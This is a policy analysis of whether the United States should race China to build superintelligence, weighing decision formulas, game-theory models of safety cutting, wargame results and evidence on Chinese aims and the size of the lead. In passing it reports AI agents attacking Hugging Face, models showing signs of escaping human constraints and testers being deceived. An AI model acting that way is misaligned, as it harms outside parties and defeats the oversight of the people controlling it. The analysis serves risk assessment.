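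- If progress is gradual, p and r might both be 0.05, and d might be only 0.1 because neither country could dominate the other. The limit is 0.029, so the United States should hold back.
- If progress is sudden, p and r might both be 0.4 and d might be 1. The limit is 0.2, so the United States should again hold back.

Building comes out ahead only if somebody combines the 5 percent risk from the gradual future with the high stakes of the sudden one.

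These numbers are invented, and Katzke and Futerman don't estimate how much a leap would raise the risk. They also accept that a country might pull ahead through steady progress, though they think this less likely. Their critique applies to Aschenbrenner, who expects both a decisive advantage and a very fast leap. But it isn't enough to decide the question if China is very likely to build. With q at 0.9, the limits in the two futures rise to 0.13 and 0.9, and the United States should build in both.

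The belief in a decisive advantage causes another problem for people who want to race, because an American project would have trouble forestalling China without also provoking it. If Chinese leaders shared the belief, they would see the project as a threat to their country's survival. Katzke and Futerman point out that China could keep up if its spies stole the research. If security were too good for that, China would have a reason to attack data centres or chip factories before the Americans finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or a limited conventional strike.

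Rendall and colleagues are less sure about the attack. They find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless research, especially while officials still regard superintelligence as science fiction. They think war would become more likely if one side's systems were plainly going through an intelligence explosion.

### Would superintelligence be decisive?

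Other scholars doubt the decisive advantage itself. If they are right, Chinese superintelligence would be much less frightening and d would be low.

In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that nuclear weapons would still protect a state from an enemy with superintelligence, unless that enemy could destroy all of them before the state fired them or stop every one it launched. Nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without defeating its army first. North Korea has about 2 percent of China's population and a tiny economy, yet its weapons make it quite secure against invasion. The United States has thousands more warheads and still can't force it to disarm.

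Fearon thinks both are very unlikely. A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores, all at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation, so even a brilliant AI would struggle to estimate the strike's chance of success. A cyberattack might disable the enemy's command system, but probably only for a while, and worried states could disconnect more of their systems from outside networks.

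Missile defence looks even harder to him. An enemy could add decoys, use missiles that change course unpredictably, or smuggle in a small bomb the way traffickers smuggle drugs.

Inventions also take time to change militaries, as Ding and Dafoe (2021) found when they studied electricity in *Engines of Power*. Electricity is a general-purpose technology, meaning it keeps improving, spreads into many kinds of work and depends on other inventions to be useful. The US Navy could have used radio in 1899 but took about 15 years to adopt it fully, partly because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority at sea. Russia had few electrical engineers and no leading electrical companies. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of its two main armies had only 25 telephones. The Germans, who could read Russian marching orders, took 100,000 prisoners.

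Russia did much better with submarines, which needed a narrower set of skills, and its best submarines matched those of other countries. Ding and Dafoe conclude that general-purpose technologies favour countries with a strong industrial base and change warfare slowly. If AI follows electricity's timetable, its largest military effects might not come until around the 2050s.

That date rests on a single historical case, and Ding and Dafoe wrote before today's AI agents existed. Electric motors couldn't design the factories that used them or train the people who worked there, whereas a superintelligence might do both. Mining, manufacturing and reluctant officers would still slow a new fleet of drones, but would do much less to slow a cyberattack, which an AI could write and launch from computers that already exist.

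The Modern War Institute article *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* allows that superintelligence might produce a "wonder weapon" that gets through cyber defences and disables an enemy's command systems. It quotes a comparison of a country with the only superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. Rendall and colleagues suggest that people trying to predict whether a superintelligence could defeat nuclear deterrence may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

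Fearon makes a good case that if we assume a system could have any power physics allows, no policy offers protection, and racing makes little sense either, because nobody could trust even their own government with such a system. As Rendall and colleagues note, this doesn't prove that such powers are impossible. But it does mean that advocates of racing have to explain what the system would do to Chinese submarines, rather than simply call it decisive.

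The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) argues that if nuclear deterrence survives AGI, the winner of the race won't rule the world, and if deterrence fails, the world is in grave danger whoever wins. Someone who wants to race could accept this and still prefer that the danger come from the United States rather than China. But LawAI is right that winning wouldn't restore the safety people had before.

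Fearon's argument is persuasive for systems that people can foresee, but much less certain for a true superintelligence. Even if he is right, d isn't zero. For example, he accepts that better targeting could help China attack Taiwan. He also says he has no considered view on AI that acts on its own, so his argument lowers d without changing p or r. With q at 0.2, r at 0.3 and d close to zero, China's progress could justify a risk of only about 6 percent.

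### Comparing defeat with extinction

People who agree about all the military facts can still disagree about d. Losing control of a superintelligence might lead to human extinction, while Chinese dominance presumably wouldn't, and people can disagree about how much worse extinction would be.

The physicist Arthur Compton faced a similar question during the Manhattan Project, when scientists worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Katzke and Futerman quote him as saying it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". The remark comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who wrote that he would have stopped the project if the chance of disaster had been more than about three in a million.

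Buck published this figure 14 years after the first test, so it may not be exact. Taken literally, it is a very strict limit. If Compton gave Germany an even chance of building a bomb, and the physical danger was the same for both countries, the formula implies that he considered extinction more than 300,000 times as bad as a Nazi victory. A 10 percent risk from superintelligence is over 30,000 times his limit. The physicists could also calculate whether the air would burn, and they satisfied themselves that it wouldn't, but nobody can do a similar calculation for superintelligence.

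Some people in the Cold War said "better dead than Red". Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, warn that similar thinking could lead officials to tolerate a "double-digit risk of losing control" rather than fall behind a rival. President Kennedy took a risk that large in the Cuban Missile Crisis. He put the chance that it would lead to nuclear war at between one in three and even, as Katzke and Futerman (2025) note in *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security*.

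Setting d at 1 can make sense if you care only about the survival of the American state, since the state might end in either case. It is much harder to defend if you care about Americans as people, because most of them would probably still be alive under Chinese dominance. They might be badly oppressed for a very long time, and some would rather die. But their children or grandchildren might one day be free, which extinction would rule out.

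About 96 percent of the people at risk aren't American. Somebody in Indonesia might see little difference between American and Chinese dominance, so their d would be close to zero. With q at 0.2 and r at 0.3, that person would accept a risk of about 6 percent, while an American official who set d at 1 would accept 20 percent on their behalf. People in Taiwan might set d higher than most Americans would. A US government can claim some consent to such a gamble from its own voters, but not from people in other countries.

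### What economic models add

The formula treats a controlled superintelligence as worth no more than having none. But a controlled superintelligence could make people much richer and cure many diseases. Economists have tried to estimate how much risk those benefits could justify, even without a rival.

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how long society should keep running a hypothetical AI that makes the economy grow by 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. Americans' willingness to pay for safety suggests that they value a year of life at about six times what an average person consumes in a year.

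The answer depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money falls as people get richer. Suppose the AI carries a 1 percent annual risk of extinction. If each doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing, society should run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. Under a standard assumption that the benefit falls faster, it should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4 percent. If the annual risk is 2 percent, society should never start in either case.

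Under the more cautious assumption, even infinite wealth would raise an average American's wellbeing by only about a sixth, and ordinary economic growth would eventually provide a good part of that gain. So Jones finds that people should accept a one-time extinction risk of at most about 7 percent in exchange for infinite wealth.

If the AI also halved the death rate, the acceptable one-time risk would rise sharply, to between 25 and 30 percent, because a longer life is a much better reward for risking death than extra wealth. Jones's model treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. He notes that many people consider extinction worse, and treating it that way would lower all his limits.

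The philosopher Nick Bostrom goes further in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is fatal if untreated, since everybody alive today will die without better medicine. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average and that a successful superintelligence would extend this to 1,400. Under these assumptions, building it immediately increases life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 percent. If it added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

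*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* counts only people who already exist, so the loss of all future generations doesn't matter in its calculation. Bostrom has said in a discussion of the paper that he wouldn't argue this is the correct point of view. Even people who shared it would disagree about the timing. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose by going early, so they should want superintelligence sooner than people who are young and comfortable. The consent of the world's poor might therefore be easier to get than the example of Indonesia suggests, provided they could expect a fair share of the benefits.

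Bostrom's 97 percent figure comes from comparing building now with never building, but a government could also wait. When he allows for delay, he often finds it best to reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment, while researchers study the finished system. A close race would make that pause very hard to maintain.

Under his assumptions, a remaining life expectancy of 40 years means about a 2.5 percent chance of dying during each year of delay. Waiting one year is therefore worthwhile if it cuts the risk from superintelligence from 10 percent to below about 8 percent. If Amodei is right about how much an extra year or two of alignment work would help, waiting is the better choice even in a model that ignores future generations, unless China would use the time to build superintelligence first.

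## Does a race make states cut safety work?

So far, this report has treated the chance of losing control as fixed, and asked how a government should weigh it against China's progress. A race could raise that chance, because a state that skips tests or moves researchers from safety to capabilities may finish sooner. Researchers have modelled when a state would make these cuts. There is much less evidence about real governments, though in May 2026 President Trump called off an order on testing AI models because he thought it might endanger America's lead over China.

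### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins.

Suppose a team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. A team with a capability of 0.9 and a safety level of 0.6 scores 0.3, so it loses to a weaker team with a capability of 0.7 and a safety level of 0.2, which scores 0.5. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works, and if the AI doesn't work, it causes a disaster for everybody. The chance of disaster is therefore 80 percent, but it would have been 40 percent if the more careful team had won.

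A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. The team doesn't care who wins when e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1. The parameter µ measures how much ability matters compared with cutting corners. When µ is close to 0, skill gives a team almost no advantage, so every team drops all precautions.

Suppose there are n teams and none knows how capable anybody is, itself included. A team considers lowering its safety by a small amount ε. This raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e. But it also makes disaster more likely by ε in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is 1/n of the time. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

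(ε/µ) × s × e = ε/n, so s = µ/(en)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

With two teams, full enmity and µ at 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01, and because a win is worth 0.5, it gains 0.005. But a win is now worth 0.01 less in the half of cases it would have won anyway, so it also loses 0.005. Neither team can do better by changing only its own choice, which makes this a Nash equilibrium. Each team's expected payoff is 0.25, but it would be 0.5 if both chose complete safety.

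Knowledge makes the race more dangerous. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams gamble and strong ones are more careful. If everybody knows everything, the most capable team always wins, and its safety level is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. With full enmity and a lead of 0.3, it can afford a safety level of only 0.3, because at any higher level the runner-up would find it worthwhile to cut its own precautions and overtake. These are the chances of disaster that the formulas give when µ is 1:

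| Teams | Enmity (e) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Extra teams usually add danger. The one exception is when ability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own ability. More teams can then reduce the danger, because the winner is unlikely to be weak enough to risk cutting safety work. With µ at 6 and e at 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 2.1 percent with two teams to 0.5 percent with five.

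Enmity (e) makes a government willing to accept more risk, as d, the badness of Chinese dominance, did in the earlier calculation. In this model, it also leads the government to create more risk. When two teams know nothing about capabilities and µ is 1, increasing e from 0.6 to 1 raises the chance of disaster from 17 to 50 percent. So an official who says a Chinese victory would be as bad as extinction may be helping to make extinction more likely.

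The result about knowledge may not count against Harris and Harris's call for better intelligence on Chinese AI, because real governments could use what they learn to agree on a slower pace, while the teams in the model can't. Knowing a rival's capabilities is also different from knowing whether it is keeping a promise. Armstrong and colleagues themselves warn that secrecy can get in the way of building trust.

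Nobody can measure µ or e for the United States and China, so the percentages aren't forecasts. The model also assumes that cutting safety always makes a team faster, but weak containment can also slow a team down. OpenAI put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold after its agents attacked Hugging Face. The risk of delay should encourage even a hurried project to prevent failures that would stop its work, but it gives much less protection against a flaw that stays hidden until the system is very powerful.

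### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma?

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, models a simpler choice for two countries. Each can develop AI at a baseline pace or accelerate by giving less priority to reducing risk. In the model, one of them is certain to build AGI. The first to do so gets a payoff of A and the other gets B. If only one country accelerates, the other still comes first with probability x, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, each country loses c, which represents dangers such as loss of control, misuse and war.

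Suppose A is 100, B is 20, x is 0.2 and c is 10. The payoffs are as follows, with the American one first:

| | China keeps to baseline | China accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **US keeps to baseline** | 60, 60 | 26, 74 |
| **US accelerates** | 74, 26 | 50, 50 |

Whatever China does, the United States does better by accelerating, and the same is true for China. This is a prisoner's dilemma: both accelerate and get a payoff of 50 each, when they could have had 60 each by holding back. Promising to hold back wouldn't change the outcome, because each side would gain by breaking its promise even if it fully trusted the other.

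Now raise c to 30:

| | China keeps to baseline | China accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **US keeps to baseline** | 60, 60 | 6, 54 |
| **US accelerates** | 54, 6 | 30, 30 |

If China keeps to baseline, the United States now does best by doing the same, but it would still accelerate if it expected China to. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game, and with these payoffs it is also a trust dilemma. The switch comes when c equals (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is 24 here. If a catastrophe counted as a loss of 1,000, acceleration would have to add only 2.4 percentage points of risk for c to reach 24.

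Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma from the start. To the dangers of war and loss of control they add a third, which is that a small group that commanded the system could overthrow democracy at home. They illustrate the dilemma with the following payoffs, again with the American one first:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
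| **US races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The paper's payoff table fits its argument only if each cell lists the column player's payoff first. Read in the usual order, with the row player's payoff first, the table would make holding back the better choice even against a rival that races.

With these numbers, the United States should hold back if it sees more than an 11 percent chance that China will too. Katzke and Futerman conclude that inspections could be far from perfect and still work. But that conclusion depends on how much better mutual restraint is than a race, and they chose a gap of 10 to 1. In the RAND example with c at 30, the United States would need to be 80 percent sure that China will hold back. The general formula for the required confidence in that model is (0.5 − x)(A − B)/c. So the danger the countries believe they face determines which game they are playing and, if it is a trust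 dilemma, how much they must trust each other.

*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post by a philosophy teacher, works out what a government would have to believe about control. If China holds back, the United States can build nothing, which counts as 0, or build alone, which brings either victory or doom. If doom is as bad as victory is good, building alone is a mistake only when the chance of doom is above 50 percent. That limit falls to 10 percent if doom is nine times as bad, and to 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. Above the limit, the United States does better to hold back if China does, which makes the race a trust dilemma. Many researchers put the risk at 10 percent or more, so by their estimates the race probably is one.

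This limit doesn't depend on how bad losing the race would be, because nobody can lose to a rival that isn't racing. But the worse losing would be, the more each side must trust the other before it holds back. Suppose the chance of doom is 20 percent and doom is nine times as bad as victory is good. If losing is exactly as bad as winning is good, holding back is the better choice for the United States only if it is at least 44 percent sure that China will hold back too. If losing is five times as bad, it must be 71 percent sure. Fear of losing to China therefore can't turn a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma, though it can make the necessary trust very hard to reach.

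Both governments also have to see the danger. If American officials put the chance of doom at 20 percent and Chinese officials put it at 2 percent, and both consider doom nine times as bad as victory is good, then China would race even if it trusted the United States completely. Abraham and colleagues assume that the two countries share one assessment and acknowledge that real governments may not. A commenter on the post noted that superintelligence might save a leader from dying of old age. A leader who thought so would value victory more and accept a higher chance of doom. The post's author replied that government officials, unlike some heads of AI labs, mostly aren't thinking about this.

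The RAND model also favours racing by assuming that the cost c is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. Once China accelerates, the United States therefore adds no danger by joining in. If a second racer raised c from 10 to more than 34 in the first example, the United States would do better to hold back even while China accelerated. Two rushed projects could plausibly be more dangerous than one, since either might lose control and the two countries might also fight, but nobody knows whether they would be more than three times as dangerous.

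Restraint also becomes harder as AGI gets closer. In a second version of the model, the countries choose a pace and keep to it over many rounds, earning something from ordinary AI until AGI arrives. In the first example, accelerating alone brings an extra 14 if AGI arrives. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, both countries will keep to baseline as long as each earns about 1.6 more per round from mutual restraint than it would from accelerating alone. If the chance is 50 percent, each has to earn 14 more per round. A government that plans to race now and negotiate when superintelligence is near would therefore be negotiating when the temptation to cheat is greatest.

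### Playing out the race

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes 43 sessions of a role-playing game called Intelligence Rising that Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Teams play the American and Chinese governments and big technology companies. Each turn they choose policies and divide their research effort, and they can keep their moves secret. A facilitator decides what happens, often with dice. If a team builds an AI powerful enough to transform society as much as farming or the steam engine did, a dice roll usually determines whether it is safe.

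No team delayed deploying such a system because of imminent safety concerns, even though the facilitators explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. Many players knew the dangers well. At least 39 of the games included people who worked in AI development or governance, or were training to. Teams playing companies often lectured governments about safety while neglecting it themselves, then rushed to catch up on safety work at the end or tried to get a government to pay for it.

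Players in the games usually portrayed China as at least as careful about safety as the United States, and the companies as less responsible than either government. Some teams agreed to pause well before building the most powerful systems, which often prevented a catastrophe. But in the few games where countries agreed to slow down or to build the final system jointly, someone usually cheated, and the side that was behind often attacked the side that was ahead.

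These results are suggestive, but the game may have produced some of them. The three facilitators helped design it, judged the players' moves and wrote the paper. They filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. They also deliberately made AI progress fast, and teams had fixed conditions for winning. A player who delayed deployment at the end of a session might have missed the climax. Most players came from Europe or the United States and were less comfortable playing Chinese officials, so China's caution in these games is better evidence of how the players think than of how Beijing would act.

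Games like this are useful for finding sequences of events that planners hadn't considered. In several, a team led for most of the session and then discovered that a rival had stolen its work. But the games can't show how often such events would happen in reality. Katzke and Futerman cite them to support the claim that a state falling behind might attack, but they show only that informed people can find attacking reasonable in a game, where no lives are at stake.

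The 43 races also cannot show whether racing itself reduces safety work, because there is no comparison group. Researchers could test this by telling half the groups that the rival is level with them and the other half that it is three years behind, then comparing how much each half spends on safety.

### The case against racing and the replies

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that racing is bad even for the country most likely to win. They use "racing" to mean acting mainly to reach AGI before anyone else. Like Katzke and Futerman, they start by granting what supporters of a race usually assume, including that AGI gives its owner a decisive advantage and that a rival is racing or soon will be.

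Much of their case is that a race leaves less time for safety work. A safety test is useful only if the developer can act on a bad result. If a test shows that the next model will exceed the level researchers know how to handle, the developer has to be able to wait, and in a race waiting risks falling behind. If development goes twice as fast, researchers also have half as long to study each generation of models, or to use it for safety research, before a more capable one replaces it.

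They add that alignment research would not prevent a war over the project or stop a small group from seizing power with an obedient AGI. Laws and treaties could reduce those risks, but legislatures can't match a doubling in a laboratory's speed and still pass good laws.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum show how each part of the argument changes one country's payoffs:

| Stage of the argument | Neither races | It races alone | Both race | Only the rival races |
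|---|---|---|---|---|
| The view they oppose | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After adding the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting the decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

They ask readers to trust only the order of the numbers. The first row is a prisoner's dilemma and the last is a trust dilemma. Adding the dangers of a race makes the dilemma worse but doesn't end it, because a country still gets 4 by racing alone and 3 if neither races. Only the last step makes mutual restraint clearly better than racing alone, and it assumes that countries can cooperate well enough to benefit. Someone who doubts that China would keep an agreement has little reason to accept that assumption.

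They could have made a stronger argument from their own premises. A country that raced alone would also risk losing control, but they lower the payoff only for the case in which both race. If they had also subtracted 2 points from the payoff for racing alone, the game would have become a trust dilemma at the second row, without appealing to the benefits of cooperation. Their argument would then be similar to that of *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, and it would depend mainly on how likely a loss of control is.

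Supporters of racing can answer that safety research needs capable models. Researchers can't learn much about superhuman systems from weak ones, and better models can do more of the research themselves. The experiments in which Claude agents reduced ten known alignment failures within two days support this. But this argument is mostly a reason not to stop too early. Once a model is good enough to do useful alignment research, a careful developer would want to spend a long time using it before building the next one, and a race makes that harder.

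A harder objection is that the rival may race whatever the United States does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that nobody can be certain of this, and that a country that holds back makes its rival less likely to race. They take no position on what a country should do if it is certain. Their reply is plausible, but they give no example of a state giving up a decisive technology because its rival did, and predicting how Beijing would respond to American restraint requires evidence about Beijing.

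A supporter could also argue that racing now allows more safety work later, because a country far ahead can slow down without being overtaken. Armstrong and colleagues' model partly supports this: when everyone knows everyone's capability, a bigger lead makes the winner more careful. But the leader in that model uses its whole advantage for safety, while a real government might prefer to use its lead to get further ahead.

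### What governments have done

The clearest case of rivalry working against a safety measure comes from May 2026. Trump was due to sign an order setting up a voluntary programme for companies to submit powerful new models for government testing 90 days before release, but he called off the ceremony a few hours beforehand. *Trump scraps signing AI executive order to keep 'lead' over China* (Dang and Quaggin) quotes his explanation that the United States was "leading China" and that he did not want anything to get in the way. Two weeks later he issued a version that cut the testing period to 30 days, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank.

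Competition with China may not have been the real cause. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) attributes the decision to lobbying. Trump also had a record of opposing such rules. Soon after taking office in January 2025, he told officials to end his predecessor's measures on advanced AI, and the Associated Press (2026) noted that anything like government screening of models would have been a big change for him. If he would have weakened the order anyway, competition with China only gave him a reason he could state publicly. That still matters because opponents of a rule need a public argument, and the Carnegie Endowment describes competition with China as the one they constantly use.

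In November 2025 Trump had already warned that separate AI rules in each state could let China overtake the United States, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Claims Overregulation Will Allow China To Beat US* (2025). He wanted a single federal standard, which could in principle be strict. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that OpenAI made a similar argument against rules on training models with copyrighted material. Such rules would cost OpenAI money whether or not China had an AI industry, so its argument is poor evidence that competing with China requires looser rules.

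The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title and calls it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win. That makes speed a national goal, but doesn't show that officials dropped any safety measure to achieve it.

Other evidence suggests that both states are becoming more cautious. Even the shortened order created a testing programme, and a national security memorandum followed four days later. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, describes the two as a turn away from the fairly free hand the administration had given companies. China has also been speeding up work on AI regulation, according to The Star's *Trump scraps signing AI executive order to keep ‘lead’ over China* (2026). An analyst quoted there thinks both countries are coming to accept that the most advanced models aren't ordinary consumer software. This evidence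 shows at least that a state can compete hard and add rules at the same time.

None of this shows that rivalry caused the caution. The American measures came after a powerful new Anthropic model made officials worry about bank security, and the measures might have come without China. The American decision to share information about nuclear safety devices with the Soviet Union is a better example of rivalry causing caution, because it would have made no sense without a nuclear-armed rival.

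Rivalry probably affects some kinds of safety work more than others. A government that fears China has good reason to protect model weights from spies and find weaknesses in its own networks, since both help it compete. It has less reason to accept a three-month wait before release or a long study of whether a model is deceiving its testers. The June order fits this pattern, because it told agencies to use AI to strengthen their cyber defences while giving testers 60 fewer days than the earlier draft. One order can't establish the pattern, but a project built to beat China would face the same incentives, and it could protect its models well without leaving enough time to test them.

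## Is China racing to superintelligence, and what could an American lead buy?

There is no good public evidence that the Chinese state is racing to build superintelligence, though Chinese companies are working hard to catch up with American ones and some want AI that improves itself. The best public measure suggests they are about half a year behind. The United States could use a lead of that size for safety work, but half a year may be far too short, and a government that feared China might refuse to use it that way.

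### Signs of a race

The Commission and Harris and Harris infer China's aims mostly from its spending, which an ordinary industrial policy could also explain. When the Commission published its 2024 report, commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. The journalist Garrison Lovely, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, looked for evidence of this in the report's 793 pages and found only a handful of mentions of AGI, all in passages recommending that the United States race to build it.

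Lovely also checked the Chinese government's 2017 AI plan, which aims for world leadership by 2030 and an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan, or about $190 billion. By 2024, one market forecast had China's industry reaching $155 billion by 2030, so the target looks like ordinary growth. He compared Helberg's claim to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. The Soviets turned out to have four intercontinental missiles to the Americans' dozens.

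Lovely claimed only that the Commission hadn't shown that China was racing, and didn't claim to know that it wasn't. A 2017 plan is also poor evidence of what Chinese leaders want now, because it came out five years before ChatGPT.

Chinese developers' own words are better evidence. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reports that they are competing with American companies to build self-improving AI. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea", according to jacquesthibs (2026) in *Trump on superintelligence*. Self-improving AI could start an intelligence explosion, so a company that built it might reach superintelligence without having set out to. But jacquesthibs's impression is that Chinese companies take AGI seriously and superintelligence much less so. A company might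 want a self-training model just to make its next product cheaper.

Some Chinese academics talk openly of winning. In *The Idiotic Logic of China's AI Great Leap Forward*, Fang Shimin (2026) describes a meeting at Tsinghua University where a vice-dean from Peking University predicted that China would certainly overtake the United States in AI within three to five years. One of his reasons was that China has central leadership and can mobilise the whole country, but Fang replies that the United States got ahead without either.

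The Next Web reported that in September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If the agencies are right, those companies badly want to catch up. But copying American models is a better way to stay close behind the United States than to reach superintelligence first.

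### Reasons for doubt

In *The most dangerous fiction* (2026), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes that the story of China racing to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues quote this passage and also draw on *When the chips are down* (2026), which he wrote with Lu, Snell and Hashim about technology companies as power brokers in the US-China rivalry. Rendall and colleagues argue that much of the lobbying comes from the tech industry, and that groups with inside knowledge and something to gain have exaggerated foreign threats before.

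That explains why Americans might overstate the danger, but it isn't evidence about Beijing. Rendall and colleagues come closer to such evidence when they observe that neither country has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. The United States has repeatedly loosened its limits on chip exports. Chinese companies publish the weights of their best models, and Zhou Li (2026), in *From Technological Change to Global Governance*, presents this as a national strength. A government that expected superintelligence to decide who rules the world would be unlikely to let its companies give away their best models. But Beijing might stop them once the models become powerful enough, and it could be keeping better ones secret.

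Official Chinese writing on AI is mostly about using it. In a People's Daily essay, *China's Three Paths to Leading Global AI Governance*, Chen Zhimin (2026) describes the government's "AI+" programme and President Xi's wish to see AI in every industry. He quotes Xi as saying that AI must always remain under human control. But Chen also writes that China will speed up breakthroughs in basic AI theory and core technology over the five years to 2030. The chips and models that run a factory can also train a more capable model, so a government that wanted AI only for industry would still acquire much of what it needed for a race.

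Beijing's worries about AI also differ from Silicon Valley's. In *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026), Catherine Thorbecke writes that China dismissed September's warnings about human extinction as "fearmongering" and worries more immediately that people will use AI to tear society apart. If Chinese officials consider rogue AI far-fetched, they have less reason to fear a race.

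### The article in *Qiushi*

Two months later, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's journal of theory, published a much graver warning. *How to Respond to the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance* (Qing Yuan, 2026) says the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It warns that during an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect, and could even threaten human survival.

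According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, an expert on Chinese AI policy, calls this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Other readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. The translation is also disputed, since some Chinese readers take the phrase to mean a looser "intelligence burst".

The warning is one sentence in a paragraph that also covers faked recordings of politicians, attacks on water systems and autonomous weapons. Qing Yuan asks governments to leave industry room to experiment and to set safety limits that nobody may cross, but doesn't call for slowing down. The article also suggests countries build trust by first cooperating on less sensitive matters such as disaster relief. It came out three days before Xi met Trump, so its editors may have been writing partly for a foreign audience.

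There are two reasons to think the sentence was more than a slip. First, *What Real Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?* (2026) repeated it word for word on Qiushi's website on 27 November, after foreigners had noticed it. Second, the same website had already treated loss of control as a real danger in July, when it published Zhong Yan's *Who Should Take the Blame if AI Gets Out of Control?* (2026), which discussed the attack on Hugging Face. Zhong cited Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that people lose control completely. He blamed the American preference for leaving AI to the market, and insisted that the answer was to govern AI better, never to refuse to develop it. So Fang's claim in October that nobody in China could hold such a discussion was already wrong.

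These articles make it more likely that China would consider mutual restraint, because a government that sees no danger has no reason to. But they don't show that China would hold back alone, since many American executives have also said that AI could kill everyone and have kept building it.

On balance, China looks like a determined follower. That is still serious competition, and it could quickly become a race without any change in the companies or chips involved. Evidence about Chinese aims therefore goes out of date fast, and a project lasting several years could not rely on the evidence available when it began.

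### How long is the lead?

One of the most useful independent measures of AI capabilities is the research organisation Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many tests into one scale so that people can compare models released at different times. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in the October issue of *The Epoch Brief* that in cybersecurity the best open-weight model scores about the same as the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Since the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American, this gap is roughly the American lead in cybersecurity.

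Other results suggest a smaller gap. Zhou notes that the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, fourth among 189 models and above Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. He also writes that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 beat the American models GPT-5.6 and Mythos 5 on one test of finding software flaws. That result is hard to reconcile with a six-month gap in the same field, unless GLM-5.3 is unusually good at that test. An index built from many tests is the better guide, because a developer can train a model to do well on any single test.

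By both measures, China is a short distance behind. The size of the gap is less certain, because a ranking can't be converted into months. Fourth place might mean a few weeks behind the leader or most of a year. Both measures also compare only released models. Anthropic and OpenAI have stronger unreleased models, which would make the true lead longer, but Chinese companies may have some too. Seven months is a reasonable working estimate, though three or twelve wouldn't be surprising.

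A lead in months also differs from a lead in ability. According to Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November, Claude Fable 5.2 raised the record on the index from 169 to 174, which is about four months of progress at the recent pace of about 14 points a year. That one release widened the gap in ability that Chinese developers had to close, even though no time had passed. In an intelligence explosion, the same seven months could separate two systems of completely different power.

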